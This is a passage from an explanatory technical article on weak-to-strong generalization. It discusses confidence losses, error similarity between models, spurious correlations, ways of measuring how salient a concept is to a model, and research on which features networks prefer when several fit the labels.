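Removing doubtful labels also has drawbacks. Training on only the 5% to 20% of examples where the supervisor was most confident helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. A likely problem, according to *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), is that filtering out wrong labels in mathematics can lower the quality of the remaining questions, and the student then generalizes poorly to hard ones. The paper's method improves both the labels and the questions, and on some models it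 recovered the whole performance gap.

The most successful method of Burns and colleagues was an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the weak labels:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, and the rounded answer is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold varies by batch so that half the answers round to 1, which matches the balance of the datasets. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

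The formula is equivalent to training the student on a mixture of the two answers:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct and the student gives it 20%, which rounds to 0. With α at 0.5, the target is 35%, so the student can settle there and still reject the answer. Once α reaches 0.5, the target can never fall on the supervisor's side of 50%, so the weak label can reduce the student's confidence but can't directly reverse its answer. The weak labels therefore have the most influence early in training, while α is still small and the student is learning what the task is.

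With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied far fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the true answers more often than with the weak labels they had trained on. Their accuracy also declined less during training. For large gaps between supervisor and student, ideal stopping had beaten stopping based on weak labels by about 15 points of PGR, and the confidence loss reduced this advantage to about 5.

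The loss doesn't depend on which answer is true. If the supervisor's 70% had been right and the student's 20% wrong, the target would still have been 35%, and training would have preserved the student's mistake. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so favoring the student's answer improves accuracy only if the student is right in more than half of these disagreements.

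This fits the cases where the confidence loss failed. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and it could be useless or harmful when supervisor and student were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels, so a large student's own answers were a poor guide. When the question included the supervisor's opinion, the confidence loss reached a PGR of only 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108. In that case, the easiest answer for the student was usually the supervisor's, so making the student more confident did little to correct it.

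EleutherAI found only weak evidence for the confidence loss with open models. It beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at comparable model sizes, so the two results barely conflict. EleutherAI then relied even more on the student's judgement by having a trained student relabel its own training data and training a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI expects that after many rounds the student would converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

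### Models that make the same mistakes

A student can't correct a mistake that it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how similar each student's mistakes were to its supervisor's before the weak-label training began. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

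If two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, they are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full version of the measure also accounts for the probabilities each model gives its answers.

Students gained less from supervisors whose mistakes were similar to their own, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since the correlation was −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. That correlation is statistically significant but leaves most of the remaining variation unexplained. They also note that the study does not establish causation, which would require making two models less similar without changing their capability.

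Before training, the students were right 75.1% of the time on average, and their supervisors 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' accuracy to 82.5%. A student that starts out less accurate than its supervisor can end up more accurate in this way if the two make different errors.

Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If the trend continues, a future student could share more of its supervisor's errors and so correct fewer of them.

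### Spurious correlations

In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to identify the animal partly by the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies whether a student can outperform a supervisor with this kind of bias. Photographs with unusual backgrounds are called the minority group. Their share is *m_w* in the supervisor's training data, *m_s* in the student's and *m_t* in the test data.

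Their mathematical model adapts that of Dong and colleagues, in which the supervisor's errors come mostly from noise. When the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the errors due to the spurious correlation are:

supervisor: B × (m_t − m_w)²

student: B × (m_s − m_w)²

*B* grows with the noise and with how sharply the supervisor's features separate the two groups. If the student's data has the same mix as the supervisor's, this part of the student's error is zero. If the minority instead makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and half of the test data, the supervisor's error is 0.01 × *B* and the student's is 0.09 × *B*. If *B* is large enough, the student does worse than its supervisor, however many weak labels it has.

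The mix of backgrounds matters because a line fitted to noisy data is most reliable near the average of that data. The student cannot reproduce how the supervisor's judgement varies with the background, so it learns the average of that judgement over its own images. If those images have a different mix of backgrounds from the supervisor's training data, the student averages the supervisor's judgement where it is less reliable.

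Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets, training only a final classifier on top of frozen pretrained models. Students did better with more minority images when the supervisor had learned from balanced data. When it had learned from heavily skewed data, students trained on similarly skewed images beat it, but the gain shrank as their images became more balanced. Balanced data usually protects a model from spurious correlations, but here it made the student less accurate, presumably because it contains more minority images, which a supervisor trained on skewed data labels worst.

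They then retrained each student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss more tolerant of wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. With a skewed supervisor, the confident examples included fewer minority images, so the student's data came closer to the supervisor's mix. All the models were image classifiers with frozen representations, and the results may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

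### Which errors get through

A student is most likely to copy an error when a feature of the input predicts the error and the student already represents that feature. Question length and an opinion stated in the prompt are two examples. The easier the rule is to learn, the sooner the student copies it, and the less early stopping helps. Errors that come from a small model's own quirks are harder to predict, so a larger student has time to learn the task first. The student can also avoid copying an error when it already leans strongly toward the correct answer, but not when it would have made the same mistake itself.

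A supervisor's accuracy reveals little about which errors a student will copy. A supervisor who is right 75% of the time, with scattered mistakes, could be a better teacher than one who is right 80% of the time but wrong about every long answer. Li and Cai prove a version of this for students that filter out part of their supervisors' errors. Only the remaining part affects the student, so choosing or weighting supervisors by their overall error can give a far worse result than the best choice. Choosing well requires knowing which errors the student will pick up, and that depends partly on which concepts are already salient to it.

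## What makes a concept salient to a model, and how is that measured?

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak labels work best when the intended concept is already salient to the student, but they didn't define "salient" and listed finding a good definition as an open problem. Roughly, a concept is salient if the model readily uses it given little evidence. Salience can be quantified in at least five ways, which can disagree because they don't all measure the same property.

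Information about a concept may be present in a model's activations, it may be easy to read off, and the model may use it to produce answers, but none of these guarantees the next. Suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, and an answer is correct exactly when their signs match. The two activations together determine whether the answer is correct, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. If a third activation is +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, a linear probe can read it perfectly, but the model may still not use it to produce its output. Generalization beyond weak labels depends on how easily training can get the model to use the concept, which is harder to measure than whether the concept is present or easy to read.

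### Prompting

The simplest test of salience is to describe the task to the model and see how well it does. A zero-shot prompt contains only the description, and a few-shot prompt adds some labelled examples. For the science questions, the description told the model to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. A model that does well needs very little evidence to start using the concept, so success is a good sign that the concept is salient. In tests by Burns and colleagues, performance improved drastically only with the largest models, for both zero-shot and five-example prompts.

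Replacing the true labels in five-shot prompts with weak ones lowered accuracy, probably because one or two wrong labels out of five can make a different task look like the intended one. Prompting with weak labels did worse than fine-tuning on them for smaller students, but matched or beat it for the largest, where fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally still better.

A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical in a zero-shot test. Some models can't be tested with prompts at all, including the vision models that learned from AlexNet's labels through linear probes.

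A successful prompt can also be misleading. Simple science questions probably appeared in the pretraining data in some form, and Burns and colleagues suspect that this helps prompting more than fine-tuning. Good zero-shot performance also doesn't guarantee good results from training on weak labels, as the chess results showed.

### Linear probes

Burns and colleagues proposed linear probe accuracy as another possible measure of salience. If a probe could match the best fine-tuned model, researchers could leave the model's weights unchanged and search only for the right direction in its activations, which is a much smaller problem.

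The team tested this on a subset of the language tasks, using the strong model's final activations, just before the output layer. Probes trained on true labels were right 72% of the time on average, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. So for most of these tasks, the best solution was not fully linear in the base model's final activations.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on weak labels, froze it, and trained a new probe on true labels. This probe reached 78% accuracy, which closes 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. It was also noticeably more accurate than student models fine-tuned only on weak labels.

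The student's output layer and the new probe take the same kind of final activations as input, so the student was getting some questions wrong that a linear classifier could have answered correctly from its activations. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the intended concept easier to extract from those activations, but the student's answers still reproduced some of the labels' errors.

If most of the weak labels are correct, correctness predicts them well, so training strengthens the features that encode it. Training also strengthens features that predict the supervisor's errors, and the output layer combines the two. A probe trained on true labels can use the first set of features and ignore the second.

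The experiment had no comparison with a model fine-tuned on random labels or on a different task, so part of the gain could come from exposure to the questions rather than the labels. Earlier layers may also have encoded the concept linearly all along, with fine-tuning only carrying it through to the final activations. The 78% probe needs true labels, so it shows what the student's activations contain but doesn't give a weak supervisor a way to extract it. Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on weak labels first and then looking for a probe-based method that doesn't need true labels.

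### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the standard version, 95% of the training images show the bird on its usual background. They scored each classifier on the group it classified worst, such as waterbirds on land.

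| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the classifier that had never seen a bird on the wrong background could recognize birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. It made mistakes because its score for an image was roughly the bird's score plus the background's score, so a strong enough background could outweigh the bird.

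Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where classifiers predict whether a celebrity has blond hair and rely too much on gender, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. On two language datasets, it rose by about 9 and 15 points. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, by 0.7 to 4.9 points, because the misleading cues had been useful on typical examples.

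The Waterbirds classifiers started from a model pretrained on a large image collection, so they may already have been good at recognizing birds. But the effect also appeared in networks trained from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on their worst group, images whose halves indicated different labels. A new last layer could still recover the harder picture when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. A much simpler cue can therefore keep a network from learning a concept well enough for a new last layer to recover it.

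*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* uses the same technique to measure how much information about the intended feature different training methods leave in the activations. It reports that ordinary training was highly competitive with methods designed to resist misleading cues.

Unlike weak labels, the labels in these datasets are supposed to be correct, so recognizing the bird fits them at least as well as recognizing the background. With weak labels, copying the supervisor fits better than being right. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness* that retraining the last layer can work surprisingly well without annotations of the groups, and that in some cases balancing the classes accounts for a significant gain by itself. Researchers then don't have to mark the unusual backgrounds, but they still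 need correct labels to retrain the last layer.

### How few labels are enough

If a concept is salient, a few labels should be enough to identify it. Donoway and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which the learner has a list of possible rules and each label eliminates some of them. If there are 1,024 rules and each label eliminates half of the remaining ones, ten labels identify the right rule, however complicated that rule is.

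Learning follows a different pattern when a model is taught new facts. Suppose a task depends on 20 separate facts, the model knows none of them, and each example shows one at random. On average, it takes about 72 examples for every fact to appear at least once. In *Excess Description Length*, this kind of learning speeds up as the examples come close to covering all the facts, then levels off.

Some of a real model's early improvement may just come from learning the format, such as answering "1" instead of writing a paragraph, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The count also depends on the learning rate and on the target accuracy the experimenter sets. Weak labels add another problem, because a few labels with regular errors could single out the supervisor's rule as quickly as the intended one.

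### Description length

Counting the labels a probe needs requires a cutoff for "enough". Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid the cutoff by adding up how surprising each label is as a probe learns. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's representations of the inputs, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

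There are *K* possible labels. Alice sends the first block at log₂ K bits per label, since neither of them can predict anything yet. Both then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to compress the next block. They retrain after each block until Bob has everything. A label to which the current probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ p bits, so:

description length = (size of first block × log₂ K) + sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

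If 100 yes-or-no labels are sent in blocks of 10, 30 and 60, the first block always takes 10 bits. For concept A, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 80% after 10 examples and 95% after 40. The later blocks then take about 9.7 and 4.4 bits, for a total of about 24. For concept B, the probability is still 50% after 10 examples but also reaches 95% after 40, so the total is 10 + 30 + 4.4, or about 44 bits. The two probes end up equally good, but concept A was easier to find in the representation.

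Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to identify parts of speech, and in the control task each word had a randomly chosen tag that the probe could only memorize. On the model's lowest layer, the probe scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control, which suggested that the representation encoded random tags better than parts of speech. But the description length was shorter for the real task, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the control. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. These probes were small neural networks that could memorize a lot, and a linear probe could have memorized less.

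Accuracy also differs little between trained and untrained models. In a second set of experiments, a probe on ELMo's first contextual layer identified 97.8% of parts of speech correctly, and a probe on a version with random weights in its upper layers identified 95.7%. The description lengths differed more, at 192 and 294 kilobits.

The total consists of the bits that describe the probe and the bits that describe the remaining errors. A short probe doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is easy to find, because a probe that has learned little also takes few bits to describe. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) reports that the probe's share was generally smallest for untrained models, where the probe could barely learn the features at all.

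A short description length shows only that a concept is easy to extract. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) gives a closer indication of what the learner will do, by labeling held-out examples according to two candidate rules and comparing how many bits the learner needs for each. The learner is biased towards the rule that needs fewer bits. The same method could compare "is the answer correct?" with "would the supervisor call it correct?"

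Donoway and colleagues use a related quantity to distinguish eliciting from teaching. They fine-tune the model itself, add up the bits needed to encode the training labels as it learns, and subtract the bits the finished model would need to encode the same number of new labels. If the finished model gives each correct label 95% probability, this subtracts about 7 bits from each total above, leaving 17 bits for concept A and 37 for concept B. These figures estimate how much information the model had to absorb from the labels. Random labels give roughly zero, however long training lasts. The result depends on the training procedure, so comparisons only make sense when the procedure stays the same. The paper supports the idea with proofs and toy models, and leaves tests on real models to a companion paper.

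### How far the weights must move

Burns and colleagues also suggested that if a concept is natural to a model, eliciting it shouldn't require changing the model much. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a version of this by limiting how many parameters training can change. It fine-tuned Gemma3-27b on expressions of emotional distress, a hidden behaviour this model was already known for. Changing 5% of the trainable parameters produced about as much distress as changing all of them. Two control behaviours, answering English questions in modern Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, needed at least 25%.

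Gemma can presumably write Greek and talk about birds, so this measure seems to reflect what a model is inclined to do as well as what it is able to do, which makes it attractive as a measure of salience. But the percentages refer to a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, and could change with the adapter's size. Some behaviours may also need more parameters for reasons unrelated to salience. For example, switching to Greek may need more because it changes every word of the response.

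There is also some evidence against the idea that the intended concept is the closest one. Burns and colleagues tried weight penalties and low-rank updates, and neither helped. We might expect them to have helped if learning the supervisor's errors required much larger changes to the model than learning the truth did.

### Is salience a circular explanation?

If "salient" just means "what the student ended up learning", salience can't explain why the student learned it. Research on simple features has the same problem. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts a definition that calls a feature more "available" if it is easier for models to extract and use, which comes close to restating the result. The paper avoids this by setting each feature's difficulty in advance. Each feature is the parity of a string of bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), and longer strings make the feature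 less available. The paper also lists several rival definitions of simplicity, including how easily a linear probe can decode a feature before training.

To avoid circularity, researchers need to measure salience before training on weak labels, then check whether it predicts what the student learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) does something similar for small image tasks. It estimates the description length of several candidate predictors, works out which one an ideal compressor would select for a given amount of data, and compares that predictor's features with those a trained network relies on. The two broadly matched. However, the candidates used entirely separate features, while real networks shift gradually from one feature to another.

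The measures differ in how well they suit such a test:

| Measure | Can researchers take it before weak-label training? | Does it need true labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Yes | Only to score the answers |
| Linear probe on the base model | Yes | Yes |
| Description length on the base model | Yes | Yes |
| Number of labels needed | Yes, by training a separate copy | Yes |
| Amount of weight change needed | Yes, by training a separate copy | Yes |
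| Probe after weak-label fine-tuning | No | Yes |

The 72% probe result could therefore help explain why weak labels work, but the 78% result is part of what needs explaining. Burns and colleagues report both as averages over tasks, so they don't show whether students recovered more of the gap on tasks where the first probe did well. Without that comparison, salience remains a plausible explanation that their experiments illustrate but do not test.

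A good test would also have to measure how salient the weak supervisor's answers are. A probe for correct answers might reach 90% accuracy on the base model's activations, but that result is less reassuring if a probe for the supervisor's answers reaches 95%. Training the second probe requires only weak labels, so even a supervisor who can't check the student's work could do it.

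## Which concept does a model adopt when several fit the labels?

When several rules fit a student model's labels, the one it adopts depends on how strongly it favours each rule at the start and how quickly training on the labels changes that preference. If the supervisor's errors are rare, copying them improves the average fit per label only slightly, so a student that initially favours the correct rule can keep favouring it for longer.

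### How long a head start lasts

The following illustration, which does not come from a published study, shows how quickly labels can use up a head start. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time, and the student weighs two readings of the labels as an ideal Bayesian would. The first is the truth with a 20% chance that each label is flipped, and the second is exactly what the supervisor says, which the student can predict perfectly. As with description length, each label costs minus the logarithm of its probability, here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The average costs are:

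truth plus noise: −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50 nats per label

what the supervisor says: −ln 1 = 0 nats per label

Each label therefore moves the student about half a nat towards copying. If the truth starts with an advantage of 500 nats, that advantage is gone after about 1,000 labels. The switch would be abrupt. After 900 labels the truth is still ahead by 50 nats, so the student is nearly certain of it, and after 1,100 the truth is behind by the same amount.

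Real students probably can't predict their supervisor perfectly. If the student can predict 95% of the supervisor's labels, copying has a loss of about 0.20 nats per label, and the same head start lasts for about 1,700 labels. But the student could also adopt a rule between the truth and full copying. Suppose 10% of the answers are long, the supervisor is wrong about all of them, and its other errors are scattered. The rule "correct, unless the answer is long" has a loss of about 0.31 nats per label. If this rule starts only 20 nats behind the truth, it overtakes the truth after about 110 labels, compared with about 1,700 for full copying.

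The calculation assumes that the student has a fixed list of rules, updates their probabilities exactly, and treats the supervisor's errors as independent under the first reading. Gradient descent does none of this and instead adjusts one set of weights in small steps, so the student can end up with a blend of rules. The figure of 1,000 labels is therefore not a forecast for any real model.

A 2025 forum post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, questions whether the student's hypotheses would include the supervisor's rule. In its example, a weak model assigns a probability of one half to a coin always landing heads and one half to it always landing tails. Sampling each flip separately from this model gives a mix of heads and tails. A stronger model might have both hypotheses and many others but none in which each flip is random, so it couldn't learn to imitate the sequence. A commenter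 objected that the weak model would produce all heads or all tails. That is true if the model conditions each flip on the earlier ones, but supervisors usually label each question separately, which is closer to the post's version.

The post compares imitating a supervisor to emulating an old video game console, which takes much more powerful hardware than the console itself. A student may likewise need to be far stronger than its supervisor to copy it exactly. But the post still predicts imitation if the gap in strength is big enough and there are enough labels.

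The post proposes limiting how much the labels can count in total. A Bayesian can make a partial update, for example by doubling the odds of a claim instead of becoming certain of it. Doubling the odds for every label would only delay imitation, so each further label has to count for less and less. In the example above, if all the labels together count for at most 500 full labels, copying gains at most 250 nats, which is too little to overcome the 500-nat head start. The post describes its formal details as unfinished. Someone would also have to choose the limit without knowing how large the head start is, and if the limit is too low, the student may not even be able to learn from the labels which task is wanted.

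### Inferring a concept from flawed examples

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, analyse a student that already has the right concept and only needs to work out which one the examples illustrate. They describe a pretrained model as a mixture of *K* concepts, such as different personas:

P(answer | question) = sum over k of α_k × P(answer | question, concept k)

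The weight α_k is the probability the model initially gives to concept *k*. The supervisor uses the right concept but gives worse answers. In one example, the supervisor is Falcon 7B, a small language model told to answer as a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it replied in a pirate's voice but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The student is meant to learn the voice and keep its own knowledge of films.

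Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't separate the two. In a version of the model where every concept is a linear function, the student's error is at least:

[1/(1 + η)]² × supervisor's squared bias + [η/(1 + η)]² × base model's squared bias + a term that is never negative

Here η measures how strongly training keeps the student near its base model. The student takes on the supervisor's full bias when η is zero and barely learns the new concept when η is very large. When η is 1, it keeps a quarter of the supervisor's squared bias and a quarter of the base model's, and no value of η removes both biases. This result is consistent with the theories that predict gains from weak labels, because here the student can represent the supervisor's function exactly.

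Somerstep and colleagues therefore refine the labels first. They put some of the weak examples in a prompt, ask the original strong model to answer the training questions again, and fine-tune it on the new answers. Given pirate examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 answered the film question in a pirate's voice and named Paul Newman. In the linear model, the error caused by each wrong concept *k* shrinks with the number of examples *n* in the prompt, roughly in proportion to:

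(α_k / α_right) × e^(−ρn), where ρ = (similarity)² / 36σ²

The similarity measures how closely the supervisor's version of the concept matches the true one, with 1 meaning a perfect match, and σ² is the noise in the answers. If the similarity halves, ρ falls to a quarter and the student needs four times as many examples. A concept that starts with a small α_right also needs more examples, but because the error falls exponentially, a tenfold disadvantage takes only a fixed number of extra examples to overcome.

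So more weak examples always help this student, whereas in the Bayesian illustration they eventually hurt. This is because Somerstep and colleagues assume that the supervisor's version of the right concept doesn't resemble any of the wrong concepts and isn't listed as a separate concept. If the student already had the concept "a pirate who is bad at film trivia", the examples would point to that instead. The forum post raises the same worry about pretraining data, since a strong model that has already read a lot of its supervisor's output may easily learn to imitate the supervisor.

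The team tested several methods with GPT-4o-mini as the student. In bootstrapping, the small model trained GPT-3.5, which then trained GPT-4o-mini. The team couldn't change the loss used to train OpenAI's models, so they approximated the confidence loss by pairing each question with both the weak answer and the student's own answer. GPT-4o then scored the trained students' answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions, rating their content and pirate style from 1 to 10.

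| Method | Llama 2 7B as supervisor: content | Llama 2 7B: style | Falcon 7B as supervisor: content | Falcon 7B: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.33 | 7.99 | 7.58 | 5.70 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 | 2.88 | 4.49 |
| Weak and own answers together | 7.92 | 2.38 | 6.14 | 3.57 |

With Llama 2 as the supervisor, bootstrapping transferred the style but ruined the content, while including the student's own answers preserved the content but transferred little of the style. Refinement did reasonably well on both. On mathematics problems, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 directly on weak solutions often made it much worse, while refined solutions improved it. With GPT-4o-mini, even the refined solutions gave only limited gains. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization happens only when the student does better than it did before fine-tuning, which a positive PGR doesn't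 guarantee.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of refinement in a more general version of the model. The refined labels are only as good as the strong model's guess about which concept the examples illustrate. If it infers "pirate" 80% of the time and "ordinary assistant" the other 20%, about a fifth of the new answers will be in the wrong voice, and asking more questions won't change that share. A longer prompt can help, but the model will still assign some probability to any wrong concept that could have produced the examples. Asking the strong model to correct weak answers one at a time can also fail, because it may mistake the right concept for a different one if the supervisor's version differs too much from what it expects.

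The 2025 paper also describes an idealized alternative that avoids these errors. This method identifies the concepts from the strong model's own outputs, uses the weak labels only to decide which concept is wanted, and trains the student on the strong model's examples of that concept. In a small test, the researchers clustered the strong model's answers and fine-tuned the model on the cluster closest to the weak answers. The student learned the wanted persona without losing accuracy. However, the researchers had set up the base model as a mix of one wanted and one unwanted persona, and they say the method may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

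### Easy features against reliable ones

Mixture models start from a given set of concepts and weights, but experiments that set one feature against another can show which features networks actually prefer. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) begins with a puzzling result from BERT, a 2018 language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two contain the same words. It did this even though 10% of the training examples with such an overlap had the opposite label. Probes could also recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy, so the model relied on word overlap even though a better feature was available.

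Lovering and colleagues proposed that which feature a model uses depends on how easy the intended feature is to extract compared with the spurious one, and on how many training examples show that the spurious one is wrong. They measured ease of extraction by description length, as Voita and Titov did, but trained the whole classifier instead of a probe on frozen activations.

They first tested this on a small network trained from scratch. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. There were 200,000 training examples. At first, the spurious feature and the intended feature were either both present or both absent, so either one predicted every label. The researchers then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the data with sequences that contained a 2 but had the label 0, because they lacked the intended feature. They repeated this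 with four intended features:

| Intended feature | Description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers match | 176 |
| Some two neighbouring numbers match | 242 |
| The first and last numbers match | 398 |

The spurious feature took only about 0.4 kilobits. When the intended feature was just as easy, replacing 0.1% of the data, or 200 examples, was enough to eliminate the network's errors. When the network had to compare the first and last numbers, it kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. The description length of 398 kilobits is almost twice the length of the 200,000 labels sent uncompressed, because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes.

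The team then fine-tuned T5, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an older type of network to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one of the 20 datasets, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious one was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Across the synthetic and language experiments, ease of extraction and the amount of evidence correlated significantly with which feature the models used. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models trained with rewards instead of labels.

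With weak labels, the two features swap roles, because the supervisor's rule is the one that fits every label. A small share of wrong labels might be enough for the student to learn that rule if it were as easy to extract as the truth. But if the rule is much harder to extract, as when the network had to compare the first and last numbers, the student may keep predicting the truth despite many labels that contradict it. The same tendency that leads models to learn shortcuts in ordinary training would then keep them from learning their supervisor's errors.

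Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured how a feature's availability, or how easily a network can use it, affects networks' reliance on it relative to its predictivity, the share of labels it predicts correctly. Their inputs were lists of 100 numbers that combined two hidden features. The core feature predicted 90% of labels correctly, and the shortcut predicted at most 90%. They multiplied the shortcut's signal to make it more available, then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

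When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one. When a shortcut was correct only 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong, they still relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. The bias grew with network depth and was relatively small in linear networks.

Hermann and colleagues also derive a condition for a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Such a network is more sensitive to the shortcut when:

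a_shortcut × μ_shortcut > a_core × μ_core

Here *a* is a feature's availability and μ is how far apart the feature puts the two classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The model therefore depends more on the less reliable feature if that feature is more than about 1.24 times as available. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the result predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

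In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. The team trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle was larger, the model relied too much on it, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. On Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land or water, classifiers relied on the background more than they should have, given how well it predicted the label. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at recognizing birds in unusual places. The researchers saw the same pattern in models pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so pretraining doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

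### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

We cannot tell from the size of an object or the strength of a signal which ideas are easiest for a large language model. To find out, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 ambiguous prompts in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. One prompt labelled positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for either the sentiment or the subject. Each prompt had 16 examples that fitted both rules. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 new inputs for which the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. They compared the original GPT-3 with a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

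| Standard feature against alternative | GPT-3: answers that follow the standard feature | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment against final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment against source of the review (IMDb or Yelp) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Whether one sentence implies another, against genre | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Answer to a question against the question's structure | 34.0% | 68.0% |

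GPT-3 strongly preferred sentiment to punctuation, but it also strongly preferred genre to logical implication. The instruction-tuned version favored the standard feature in all four comparisons. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks, though the two models also differed in their pretraining data. In most tests of a comment's toxicity against the group it mentioned, neither model had a clear preference.

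The researchers then replaced half of the examples with ones that contradicted the standard feature. When the alternative was punctuation, sentiment fitted only 8 of the 16 labels and punctuation fitted all 16, but the instruction-tuned model still followed sentiment on 98.0% of the test inputs. This closely resembles a student that gives correct answers even when its supervisor's rule fits the labels better. When the alternative was the source of the review, the same change made the model switch from following sentiment on 92.4% of inputs to following the source on 99.3%. A strong preference on ambiguous examples therefore doesn't show how much contrary evidence would override it.

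Changing the labels from 1 and 0 to words about the source had much the same effect, and the model followed the source on 99.5% of inputs. So a concept's salience depends on both the context and the model. The model may have ignored punctuation partly because it had trouble recognizing that feature. Even with a written explanation after each example, it followed the punctuation rule only about half the time.

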